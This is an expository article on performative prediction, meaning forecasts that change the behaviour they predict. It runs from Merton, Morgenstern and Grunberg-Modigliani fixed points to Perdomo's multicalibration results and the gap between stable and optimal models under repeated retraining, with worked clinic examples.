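# Performative prediction: forecasts that change the people they are about, compared with Molinist middle knowledge

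## How a forecast about people can change what they do

A prediction is performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. A video platform estimates that a visitor will like a certain video and puts it at the top of the page, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it and watch. A navigation service forecasts light traffic on a side road, so drivers switch to that road and it fills up. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use these cases to show that a prediction can make the predicted outcome either more or less likely. The video forecast is self-fulfilling, and the traffic forecast is self-defeating (some authors write "self-negating").

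Forecasts about nature mostly don't change what they predict. As the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Someone who forecasts what people will do can also be wrong about how the forecast will affect them and, with several forecasts to choose from, may start to choose among them for their effects. Most of the work on the subject is about how much such a forecaster can know about people's responses.

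### How a forecast reaches behaviour

A forecast affects people only if they hear it, someone else acts on it, or the system that produced it acts on it directly.

Drivers check traffic forecasts, voters read polls and traders consult models of stock prices, so these forecasts reach the people whose behaviour they predict. House-price estimates from the property website Zillow affect what houses sell for, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). Whether such a forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends a good deal on whether people want to do what everyone else is doing. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who want an empty road are hermits, and their reactions tend to defeat a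 forecast. In a bank run, each depositor wants to withdraw if the others are withdrawing, so depositors are trackers and their reactions tend to fulfil the forecast. Reactions also depend on whether, and how strongly, people believe the forecast. A price forecast that suppliers fully believe leads to a different market price from one that they half believe, so a forecaster who wants to anticipate their reaction needs to know, among other things, how credible they find her.

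Often the person a forecast is about never hears it, and a doctor, lender or teacher acts on it instead. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a literature review, compares two hospital models. One estimates the chance that a patient will be back in hospital soon after discharge. A high score prompts preventive follow-up, and the patient stays well. The other estimates the chance that a patient will die. A high score can lead the clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Both high scores predict a bad outcome, but one prompts more care and the other less, so the direction of the effect depends on doctors' habits and can't be inferred from the forecast alone. A bank that charges a higher interest rate when the predicted risk of default is high is closer to the mortality case, because the extra cost can push the borrower into default.

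Some American school districts predict each student's chance of graduating and spend extra resources on those with low scores. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use this example throughout their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. The district wants its predictions of failure to be wrong. If the programme worked perfectly, every student with a low score would graduate, and every low score would look like a mistake. In such cases, "accuracy can be a paradoxical notion" (*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, 2022).

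In the remaining route, a system acts on the forecast automatically. A ranking system estimates what a visitor will click on and orders the page accordingly. A bank can likewise automate its lending, using predicted risk to decide who gets a loan and at what rate. The person affected may not know that a forecast exists, and so has no chance to disbelieve it. There is also no doctor or loan officer who might overrule it.

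In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power over the outcome, from public ones, which can change it, and the field still uses this distinction. In their market, a prediction was public if the forecaster announced the price, and Palacio-Vera still describes public predictions as announced ones. That test fails for doctors and ranking systems, since a patient may never hear her mortality score and the score may still affect whether she lives. It seems better to keep the causal definition, under which a prediction is private only as long as no person or system acts on it. A hospital that computes risk scores and files them unread is making private predictions. It starts making public ones when a doctor first acts on a score, and the accuracy it measured before then may not last.

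### The response function

Suppose a forecaster could try every possible forecast on the same people in the same situation and write down what followed each one. The resulting list is the response function, the rule giving the outcome that follows each possible forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as

y = R(ŷ)

where ŷ is the forecast and y the outcome. If R is flat, the forecast makes no difference and the forecaster is back with the comet. If R rises, higher forecasts bring higher outcomes, as with the recommended video. If it falls, they bring lower ones: the more traffic the service forecasts on a road, the fewer drivers take it.

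A constructed example, with invented numbers, makes this easier to handle. A clinic tells each patient the probability p that they will attend their next appointment, and the patient then attends with probability

q(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

A patient who is told they have a 0.2 probability of attending attends with probability 0.4, and one who is told 0.9 attends with probability 0.75. The first forecast was too low and the second too high, but every ten percentage points added to the forecast still raise the chance of attending by five. Perhaps patients take a low number as permission to skip the appointment and a high one as an expectation to live up to, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on the reason.

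In this example the forecast changes only what the patient does next. It doesn't change the patient's age, medical history or anything else the clinic had on file when it made the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls this the outcome performative case, where the outcome y comes from a distribution D_y(x, p) that may depend on the person's features x and the prediction p. The clinic example leaves out x because all its patients are alike. They also have no memory of earlier forecasts, although a real patient who has heard several bad forecasts might well stop listening.

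The clinic cannot see the formula. In Perdomo's setting, the forecaster can only issue predictions and observe what follows. A clinic that has told every patient 0.9 has therefore seen only one point on the line, and its records contain nothing about what patients would have done if told 0.5.

### From one forecast to a whole model

Machine learning seldom issues a single number. It produces a model, a rule that takes in a person's features and returns a prediction, with adjustable numbers inside it (the parameters, written θ) that training sets. To judge a model, one picks a loss ℓ, which is a penalty for each error, and averages it over the population. The average is the model's risk:

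Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D

Here z is one person's record, including both features and outcome, D is the distribution from which the records come, and E stands for the average. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that D stays the same no matter which model an engineer deploys. Under this assumption, the engineer can test a hundred candidate models on last year's records and pick the best, because those records would have looked the same under any of them. The assumption is often false for loan applicants and patients.

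Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, dropped this assumption and kept most of the rest. In place of the fixed D they put a distribution map, which is the response function for whole models: for each model θ that one could deploy, D(θ) is the data the population would then produce. A model's expected error on the data its own deployment produces is its performative risk:

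PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The only change is that θ now appears twice, once in the error and once in the source of the data.

The clinic shows what can go wrong when one forgets the second θ. Let the model be a single number that every patient hears, and let the loss be the squared difference between that number and what happened, counting attendance as 1 and absence as 0. Suppose the clinic has been saying 0.2 to everyone, so that 40 per cent attend. On those records the forecast 0.2 has an average loss of 0.28, and the forecast 0.9 would have had a loss of 0.49. An engineer who trusted the records would keep 0.2. But if the clinic says 0.9 instead, 75 per cent attend, and the average loss comes out at 0.21. The forecast that looked far worse on the old data does better once people have heard it, and it does better because the people changed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call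 this steering, to set it apart from learning, which lowers the loss by fitting people as they already are. (Which models survive retraining on their own data, and which have the lowest performative risk of all, are separate matters.)

The distribution map D(θ) does not specify how a model changes the data, so it can cover more than changed outcomes. Kehrenberg and colleagues give two examples: bank customers may alter their payment patterns to look good to a credit model, and a family may buy books after learning that a model of students' success counts the books at home. These people are reacting to the model's rule, possibly before it has produced any prediction about them. The map also covers missing records. Fybish and Susnjak note that a bank that lends by its model's predictions ends up with data only on the loans it approved.

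Because the map is so general, it does not explain why the data changed. The basic version also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever people went through before. And it isolates one cause, the deployment of the model, while real records reflect several. An ageing population would change a hospital's data even without a model, so a hospital whose readmissions fall after it installs one cannot assume the model caused the drop.

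### Where the idea comes from

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances such as "I promise" that perform an act instead of describing one. Before the term existed, Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in his 1928 thesis that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting possible. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist under certain conditions. Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using the example of an imaginary solvent bank that becomes insolvent once enough depositors believe a rumour that it already is. His definition is narrower than current usage because the belief has to start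 out false. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, narrows it further by requiring that at least some of the people involved fail to see that their own belief helped to bring the result about.

That failure matters to anyone who learns from records, as Merton's main application shows. White unionists in America kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. The exclusion left many Black workers with little choice but to take jobs at strikebound firms, so the unionists saw the strikebreaking they expected. No amount of observation under the same policy would have corrected them. As evidence that the exclusion led to the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers.

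In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made a similar criticism of the models that economists used to compare government policies. Economists estimated from past data how people consume, invest and set prices, then held those estimates fixed while simulating a policy nobody had tried. But how people consume and invest depends partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes their behaviour. A model can therefore forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for comparing policies. Lucas proposed treating the behavioural parameters as a function of the policy, much as the distribution map treats data as a function of the model. He thought economists could hope to estimate this function only where governments changed their rules openly, so that people understood the new rules. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning,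 where the influence came from a separate prediction for each individual instead of one central forecast about the economy.

The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows what every free creature would do in any circumstances, and knows this before deciding which circumstances to create. This doctrine is called middle knowledge. A planner who had it would know how people would respond to any forecast before making one, whereas the clinic knows only how people responded to the forecasts it has already made.

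## Whether a published forecast can still come true

Morgenstern thought that a forecaster who tried to allow for people's reactions would have to keep revising the forecast forever. The clinic shows why he might think so. When it tells patients 0.2, 40 per cent attend. It corrects the forecast to 0.4, and half attend. It then announces 0.5, and 55 per cent attend. Attendance keeps changing because patients respond to each corrected forecast too. According to Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, this infinite regress first led people to believe that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

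In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon asked whether a forecast could be published that would need no correction. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices, and Simon studied election forecasts. Such a forecast is a fixed point of the response function R, meaning that it equals the outcome it brings about, so R(p) = p. At least one fixed point exists if the quantity has an upper and a lower limit, as a probability does, and if R is continuous, so that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

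For a single number between 0 and 1 the proof is short. Write the gap between outcome and forecast as

g(p) = R(p) − p

Here g is the outcome R minus the forecast. A forecast of 0 can't be too high, because the outcome can't fall below 0, so g(0) is zero or positive. Likewise, a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so g(1) is zero or negative. If R is continuous, then g is too, and by the intermediate value theorem g is zero for at least one forecast, which is therefore right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the same argument as a drawing exercise, in which a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal somewhere. When the forecast covers several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is used instead of the intermediate value theorem.

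For the clinic, the equation is

p = 0.3 + 0.5p

which gives p = 0.6. If the clinic tells every patient 0.6, then 60 per cent attend.

The clinic's corrections (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.55) were heading towards 0.6 anyway, which makes it easy to misread the theorem. The philosopher Roger Buck did so in 1963. He took it to say that correct public prediction is possible provided the series of corrected forecasts converges, so that the forecaster catches up in the end. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. To see why it is one, suppose that people respond so that R(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 0.2 gets 0.8, announces 0.8, gets 0.2, and goes back and forth for ever. A forecast of 0.5 would have been right the first time. (Whether repeated correction settles down matters a great deal to engineers who retrain models, but the 1954 result doesn't depend on it.)

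### More than one right answer, or none that the forecaster can find

There may be several fixed points. For example, if depositors believe a forecast of calm, they will leave their money in the bank, and if they believe a forecast of panic, they will rush to withdraw it, so either forecast would come true. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone in a group copies what they expect others to do, and everyone fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can be possible even where a correct private one is not. This is because people can learn from a public forecast what to expect of one another, which they can't learn from a private one.

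In the limiting case, R(p) = p, every forecast is right. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael gives the example of an oracle asked to predict which answer it is about to display. The oracle can't get this wrong. If its answer also affects other things, it can choose the answer whose effects it prefers without being any less accurate.

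Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction were those of private prediction. That conclusion seems hasty, since a forecaster who wants to solve R(p) = p has to know R. Palacio-Vera argues that the correct forecast depends on how much people believe the forecaster, who may never find out which forecast is correct. Suppose half the clinic's patients ignore its forecast and attend with probability 0.3. The response function becomes 0.3 + 0.25p, and the correct forecast drops from 0.6 to 0.4. If the clinic kept announcing 0.6 because it believed everyone was listening, only 45 per cent would attend.

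Economists also found that a correct published forecast is less certain to exist than the 1954 papers suggested. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) looked for a forecast of a market economy under uncertainty that is statistically correct given the data it is based on. Such a forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

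### Responses that jump

The cosmologist John Barrow thought Simon's argument was invalid. In a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, Barrow (1998) wrote that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to discrete systems such as choices. A voter either votes or stays at home, with nothing in between for a continuous curve to pass through.

Barrow is right about a single voter's choice, but only sometimes right about an election. If a poll forecasts a share of the vote, and each of a million voters changes their mind at a different level of the forecast, each change moves the share by a millionth, so some forecast will be right to within about one vote. There may be no accurate forecast when many people react at the same level, and institutions often cause this by acting on a cutoff.

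Suppose a school tutors every student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 0.7, and a certain kind of student has a 0.65 chance without tutoring and a 0.85 chance with it (the numbers are invented). If the forecast is below 0.7, the student gets a tutor and the true chance is 0.85. If it is 0.7 or more, the student gets no tutor and the true chance is 0.65, so no forecast in either range can be right. For a student who would have a 0.9 chance unaided, a forecast of 0.9 brings no tutor and is accurate. For a student whom tutoring lifts only from 0.4 to 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 brings a tutor and is also accurate. An accurate forecast is impossible only for students whom tutoring would lift across the cutoff, and they are presumably the ones the school most hopes to find.

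Cutoffs of this kind are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give Wisconsin's public schools as a real case, and doctors who treat everyone above a certain risk create the same kind of jump. The paper also repeats an example from the 2020 article that founded the field, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is 0.5 or less and 0 if it is higher. This is in effect a person who always does the opposite of what is forecast. A forecaster who responds to each error by announcing the outcome she just saw will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Her best forecast is 0.5, which is still wrong by 0.5.

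### Predictable, but not after being told

Contrariness doesn't require free will, or even a person. Ismael describes a box with a red and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. Anyone who can program can build one, and it would work in a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time settle everything that happens later. But in 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intelligence with full knowledge of such a world could predict everything in it, which should include what the box does.

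Part of Ismael's answer is that nothing inside the universe could have the knowledge Laplace described. However many local facts an observer collects, an influence from elsewhere could still change the result, and to rule that out she would have to know that she had collected every fact there is. The rest of the answer bears more directly on forecasting, because it would hold even for someone who knew the whole past. The box's next flash depends on what the forecaster announces, so she must work out her announcement before she can work out the flash. But whatever she announces causes the box to do something else. Extra time and computing power don't help, because the box always acts after she does.

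An onlooker can correctly predict what the box will do every time, as long as his prediction is not fed into it. When he hears the forecaster say "green", he writes "red" on a slip of paper. The forecaster could also write down a correct prediction herself, provided she kept it from the box.

The box is entirely predictable, yet any prediction announced to it will be wrong, because its response function, though simple and completely known, has no fixed point. Lack of a fixed point is therefore a different problem from ignorance. Palacio-Vera's forecaster can't find the right announcement because she doesn't know R, so better data would help her. With the box, she can know R perfectly, and better data wouldn't help because no right announcement exists.

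Philosophers have argued about cases like this since at least the 1960s. In a 1965 paper, Michael Scriven imagined an agent who never hears the prediction but has the same information as the predictor, and so can calculate the prediction and do the opposite. The outcome depends partly on who calculates faster. In Ismael's version speed doesn't matter, because the predictor has to reveal the prediction. Alvin Goldman's "Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life" (1968) tells a story about a man who finds a book that records his own future. He resolves to prove it wrong, but gets the time of the entry he meant to defy mixed up and ends up doing what he read. The story isn't contradictory, because a person can hear a forecast, want to falsify it and still fulfil it, as Peter does in the Gospels when he denies Jesus. But if a determined reader kept trying to falsify a book and always failed, each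 failure would need its own accident. Ismael takes the need for so many prearranged failures as a sign that something is wrong with how the case is set up.

Unlike the box, most people sometimes defy a forecast, sometimes go along with it and often ignore it. The harder practical question is what a forecaster can do when she doesn't know R and can't assume it is continuous.

### Forecasting at random

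The school can use a lottery to make its forecasts calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Suppose it gives a quarter of the impossible students, picked at random, a forecast of 0.699 and gives the rest 0.7. The first group gets tutors, so the lottery also determines who is tutored. That group graduates at a rate of 85 per cent and the others at 65 per cent. Overall, 70 per cent graduate, which matches the forecasts almost exactly. Each individual forecast is still incorrect, and the forecasts are calibrated only if 0.699 and 0.7 are treated as the same forecast.

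Perdomo proved in 2025 that something like this always works, and that a forecaster can find the right mixture without knowing how people respond. The standard of success is a collection C of tests. Each test c(x, p) gives a weight to every combination of a person's features x and forecast p, and the forecaster passes if the weighted errors roughly cancel:

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C

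If the only test gives everyone the same weight, the average forecast has to match the average outcome. Perdomo reads the 1954 papers this way. Other tests can cover only first-time patients, for example, or give more weight to high forecasts. A forecaster who passes a collection of such tests is multicalibrated.

Perdomo reaches this result by first solving a problem that looks harder, a game between a forecaster and an opponent traditionally called Nature. In each round the forecaster commits to a rule that turns features into a forecast. Nature sees the rule, then picks a person and an outcome, and may choose them to make the forecast wrong. The forecaster tries to keep the running total of weighted errors small enough on every test that the average error per round shrinks towards zero, whatever Nature does. If she can do this against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing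 the outcome, she can do it with patients and students, who also respond after the forecast but mostly aren't trying to make it wrong.

It is not obvious that she can. One algorithm that succeeds is K29, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. Before each forecast it computes, for every candidate p, a backlog of past errors:

S(p) = Σ k((x, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ)) (yᵢ − pᵢ)

The sum runs over earlier rounds i, and k measures how similar the present case, with forecast p, would be to the earlier one. A positive backlog means that forecasts in similar cases have been too low. K29 then follows three rules:

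- If S(1) is zero or positive, forecast 1.
- Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, forecast 0.
- Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so search between them for a p at which S(p) = 0.

Whatever outcome Nature picks, the new error never pushes further in the direction of the old ones. If the forecast is 1, the new error is zero or negative, because the outcome can't exceed 1, and the backlog at that point is zero or positive. If the forecast is 0, the signs are reversed. If the forecast is a point where S(p) = 0, there is no backlog to add to. The total error over T rounds grows no faster than about √T, so the average error shrinks like 1/√T.

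The search in the last rule works because of the intermediate value theorem, which also proves the 1954 result for a single number. The 1954 proof requires people's response to the forecast to be continuous. Perdomo instead requires k, a measure of similarity that the forecaster designs, to be continuous, so people's responses can jump by any amount.

What remains is to turn the game into a forecasting system. The forecaster plays n rounds with real people in place of Nature, each drawn at random from the population, and keeps all n rules that she used along the way. From then on, whenever a new person arrives, she picks one of the n rules at random and announces the forecast it gives. The expected error of this mixture is the average of the expected errors of the n rules. She committed to each rule before meeting the person she tried it on, so the error she recorded in that round is an unbiased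 sample of the rule's true error. Over many rounds the luck in those samples mostly cancels. (The formal version treats the accumulated luck as a martingale, a process with no tendency to drift up or down, and bounds it with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality.) With K29, a finite collection of |C| tests and probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

√(|C|/n) + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

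For a hundred tests, a million people and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 0.02.

The result answers a good part of Palacio-Vera's objection, since the forecaster only needs to issue forecasts and record what follows. She never has to write down R or find out how many people believe her. But K29's guarantee covers only tests that are continuous in p. The school's trick would therefore pass, because a test that changes gradually can't separate 0.699 from 0.7 by much. The result also requires people to keep responding in the same way after the n rounds. Each person's outcome may depend only on their own features and forecast, which rules out a navigation service that sends drivers individual forecasts, because one driver's travel time depends on what the others heard. The forecast must also leave features unchanged, though it may change outcomes. Farina and Perdomo drop this last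 condition for a related guarantee about retrained models, again by mixing at random.

### What a calibrated forecast can hide

Perdomo follows the theorem with an example that takes away much of its comfort. All the people are alike, and a person who hears forecast p does the thing in question with probability

p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p > 0.5

These people do almost exactly what they hear they will do, with a slight pull towards the middle. Because of the jump at 0.5 there is no fixed point. So let the forecaster toss a coin, saying 0.5 on heads and 0.5 + α on tails, where α is tiny. On heads the probability is 0.51, and on tails it is 0.49 + α. The average outcome is 0.5 + α/2, and so is the average forecast. On any other test c, the error is

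(0.01/2) × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α))

and this vanishes as α shrinks, provided c is continuous. To catch the forecaster out, one would have to separate the people who heard exactly 0.5 from those who heard a hair more, and even then the discrepancy would be a single percentage point.

This forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated but close to useless. Every outcome is 0 or 1 and every forecast is about a half, so the squared error is about 0.25 each time, and no single forecast given to everyone would do noticeably worse. If she had given everyone a forecast of 0, only 1 per cent would have done the thing, and her average squared error would have been 0.01. With a forecast of 1, 99 per cent would have done it, and the error would have been the same. Either forecast would have made her error twenty-five times smaller, because people would have changed their behaviour in response. She could not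 have learned this from her records, since she had never tried a forecast far from a half.

The records can also hide a forecaster's influence. Perdomo points out that outcomes under a calibrated forecaster look as if they had been drawn from her stated probabilities, so an outsider who checked her record might conclude that she was describing people well without affecting them. In the example, her influence on them is almost complete. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster leaves people alone, and no evidence of how they would have behaved under a different forecast.

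It also doesn't help in choosing between the two accurate forecasts. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both off by one percentage point, and both have a squared error of 0.01. If the forecast is about whether people will keep a medical appointment, almost nobody turns up when it is 0 and almost everybody does when it is 1.

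## What repeated retraining settles on

When a deployed model starts making more mistakes, engineers usually collect recent records and train it again. If the model itself changed the records, the new version will change them too and may soon need replacing. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues studied an idealised form of this routine, which they called repeated risk minimisation. An engineer deploys a model θₜ, collects the data D(θₜ) that result, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploys that one next:

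θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

Here "argmin" means the θ with the lowest risk. The routine is idealised because it assumes each round provides enough records to determine D(θₜ) exactly.

In the clinic, the single forecast with the lowest squared error on a set of records is the share of patients who attended. If the clinic starts by telling everyone 0, then 30 per cent attend, so it next announces 0.3. Then 45 per cent attend, so it announces 0.45, then 0.525, and so on towards 0.6. Each round halves the remaining distance, and after ten rounds the forecast is within 0.001 of 0.6.

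With contrary patients, for whom q(p) = 1 − p, retraining that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, as repeated correction did, and never reaches the fixed point at 0.5.

### Stable models and optimal models

Retraining stops at a performatively stable model, one that no other model beats on the data it has itself produced:

θ_PS = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all:

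θ_PO = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ))

Testing whether a deployed model is stable requires comparing every candidate on the data that model produced, while testing whether it is optimal requires judging each candidate on the data that candidate's own deployment would produce.

The clinic's stable forecast is 0.6. To find its optimal forecast, suppose that a share q of patients attends. The squared error of a forecast p is then

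q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

Putting in q = 0.3 + 0.5p makes the p² terms cancel, which leaves

PR(p) = 0.3 − 0.1p

The risk falls steadily as the forecast p rises to 1. The stable forecast of 0.6 has an error of 0.24, while announcing 1 has an error of 0.20, even though only 80 per cent of patients then attend. By its own measure, the clinic therefore does better with a forecast that is twenty percentage points too high than with one that matches the attendance rate.

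This happens because squared error is the sum of the squared gap between the forecast and the true rate, q, and a second term, q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable individual patients are and is largest when half of them attend. At a forecast of 0.6, the gap is zero and the second term is 0.24. At a forecast of 1, the gap adds 0.04, but the second term falls to 0.16 because most patients now do the same thing.

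"Optimal" here refers only to the clinic's error. If patients attended with probability 0.2 + 0.5p, the risk would be 0.2 + 0.1p, and the optimal forecast would be 0. The clinic would minimise its error by telling all patients they were certain to miss their appointments, and 20 per cent would then attend, compared with 40 per cent under the stable forecast of 0.4.

The optimum can also lie between the ends of the scale. In an example from the 2020 paper, each person has a feature x of 1 or −1. The model forecasts ½ + θx, and the outcome occurs with probability ½ + μx + εθx. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 0.75 for people with x = 1, which is correct. The optimal model forecasts 0.83, and the true probability is then 0.77. Here too the optimal forecast is exaggerated, and the true probability moves part of the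 way towards it.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β

The three quantities are as follows.

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model does: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one has to shift the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. When the clinic raises its forecast by 0.2, a tenth of patients switch from absent to present, so ε is 0.5.
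- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a record changes. For squared error the slope is 2(p − y), which changes by 2 when an absence becomes an attendance, so β is 2.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. With a large γ, a small change in the data can't move the best model far. For squared error γ is also 2.

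Each round of retraining leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance to the stable model. For the clinic this fraction is 0.5, which is why the distance halves. The contrary patients have an ε of 1, which equals the limit γ/β, so convergence is no longer guaranteed.

The proof compares two possible deployments, θ and φ, at a distance d from each other. Write G(θ) for the model that retraining returns after θ, and G(φ) for the one it returns after φ. The two sets of data differ by at most εd. On φ's data, the average slope at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the minimum there. On θ's data, the slope at the same place can therefore be at most βεd. But on θ's data the slope also rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from the minimum, G(θ). So G(φ) can't be far from G(θ):

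‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

(This leaves out a detail about minima at the edge of the permitted range.) If the factor is below 1, retraining brings any two starting points closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then leaves exactly one point unchanged, and repeated retraining converges to it from every starting point. The 1954 theorem required only continuity, but it gave no way of reaching the fixed point and allowed for several.

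Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and that deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so it is not strongly convex, and its minimum is at one end however gentle the slope. If θ starts slightly above 0, the outcome is slightly positive and retraining moves θ to −1. The outcome is then negative, so retraining moves θ to 1, then back to −1, and so on forever, however small ε is. Retraining may therefore not settle without strong convexity, which in ordinary supervised learning mainly makes training faster.

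The condition on ε is most often the false one in practice. A cutoff like the school's violates it, because forecasts of 0.699 and 0.7 lead to quite different outcomes and no finite ε satisfies it. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice" and give medicine, education and online search as examples.

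### Learning and steering

Suppose φ is the model now in use and θ is one that might replace it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of θ into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning means lowering the term before the brackets, which is the error θ would make on people as they now behave. Steering means lowering the term in brackets, which is the change in error that comes from people responding to θ instead of φ.

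For a clinic that now announces 0.6 and is thinking of announcing 1, the numbers are

0.20 = 0.40 + (0.20 − 0.40)

On the present records, where 60 per cent of patients attend, a forecast of 1 has an error of 0.40, against 0.24 for the forecast in use. Steering reduces that 0.40 to 0.20, because patients who hear 1 attend more often. Repeated retraining would never settle on 1, because it minimises only the learning term, which is the error on the present records.

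More records from a stable model wouldn't show whether its forecasts affect attendance. In a second clinic, 60 per cent of patients might attend whatever anyone tells them. The two clinics' records would look the same for as long as both announced 0.6. Yet announcing 1 would lower the error to 0.20 in the first clinic and raise it to 0.40 in the second.

Stability is therefore easy to check, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is hard to certify. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

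### When the stable model is the worst one

The 2020 paper proves that a stable model and an optimal one can be no further apart than 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. For the clinic, L is 1 and the bound is 0.5, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual distance is 0.4.

Then Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that the only stable model can be the worst model available, even when retraining converges to it. In their construction, deploying θ puts all the data at z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The performative risk comes to

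PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Retraining leads to θ = 0 as long as ε is below γ/β. But when ε is above γ/(2β), the number in brackets is negative and θ = 0 has the highest risk. The gap between the stable model and the best one then grows without limit as the range of permitted models widens.

The same problem arises at a clinic whose patients respond slightly more to the forecast. Suppose they attend with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the forecast. Retraining converges to 0.5, where the forecast is correct and the squared error is 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower error. If the forecast is 0, 20 per cent of patients attend, and if it is 1, 80 per cent attend; the error is 0.20 in both cases. Retraining therefore leads the engineer to the forecast at which patients are least predictable, and every check on her own data confirms that the forecast is correct.

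### Finding the optimum

An engineer can look for a better model by trying small changes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) describes a version in which she divides the population in half and deploys a slightly different model to each. If half the patients in the original clinic are told 0.55 and half are told 0.65, the errors are 0.245 and 0.235. The higher forecast has the smaller error, so she should raise the forecast. She doesn't need a model of the patients to do this.

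Small steps lead to the optimum if the performative risk is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which the search could get stuck. A convex loss is not enough for that. Miller and colleagues add a condition called mixture dominance. Take any two models and deploy the one halfway between them. The data that result must be no harder to predict, for any fixed model, than an equal mixture of the data from the original two (the condition also covers unequal mixtures). Under this condition, the performative risk curves upwards by at least

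γ − 2εβ

and is therefore convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. The original clinic is exactly at this limit, which is why its risk is a straight line. The more responsive one is past it, and its risk curves downwards.

For some kinds of response, the risk is convex no matter how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. Miller and colleagues give the example of forecasting the margin in an election, where a large forecast margin discourages people from voting. The forecast shifts the average margin in proportion to its own size but doesn't change the random variation around that average. In the clinic, by contrast, pushing attendance towards 0 or 1 reduces the variation, which rewards extreme forecasts.

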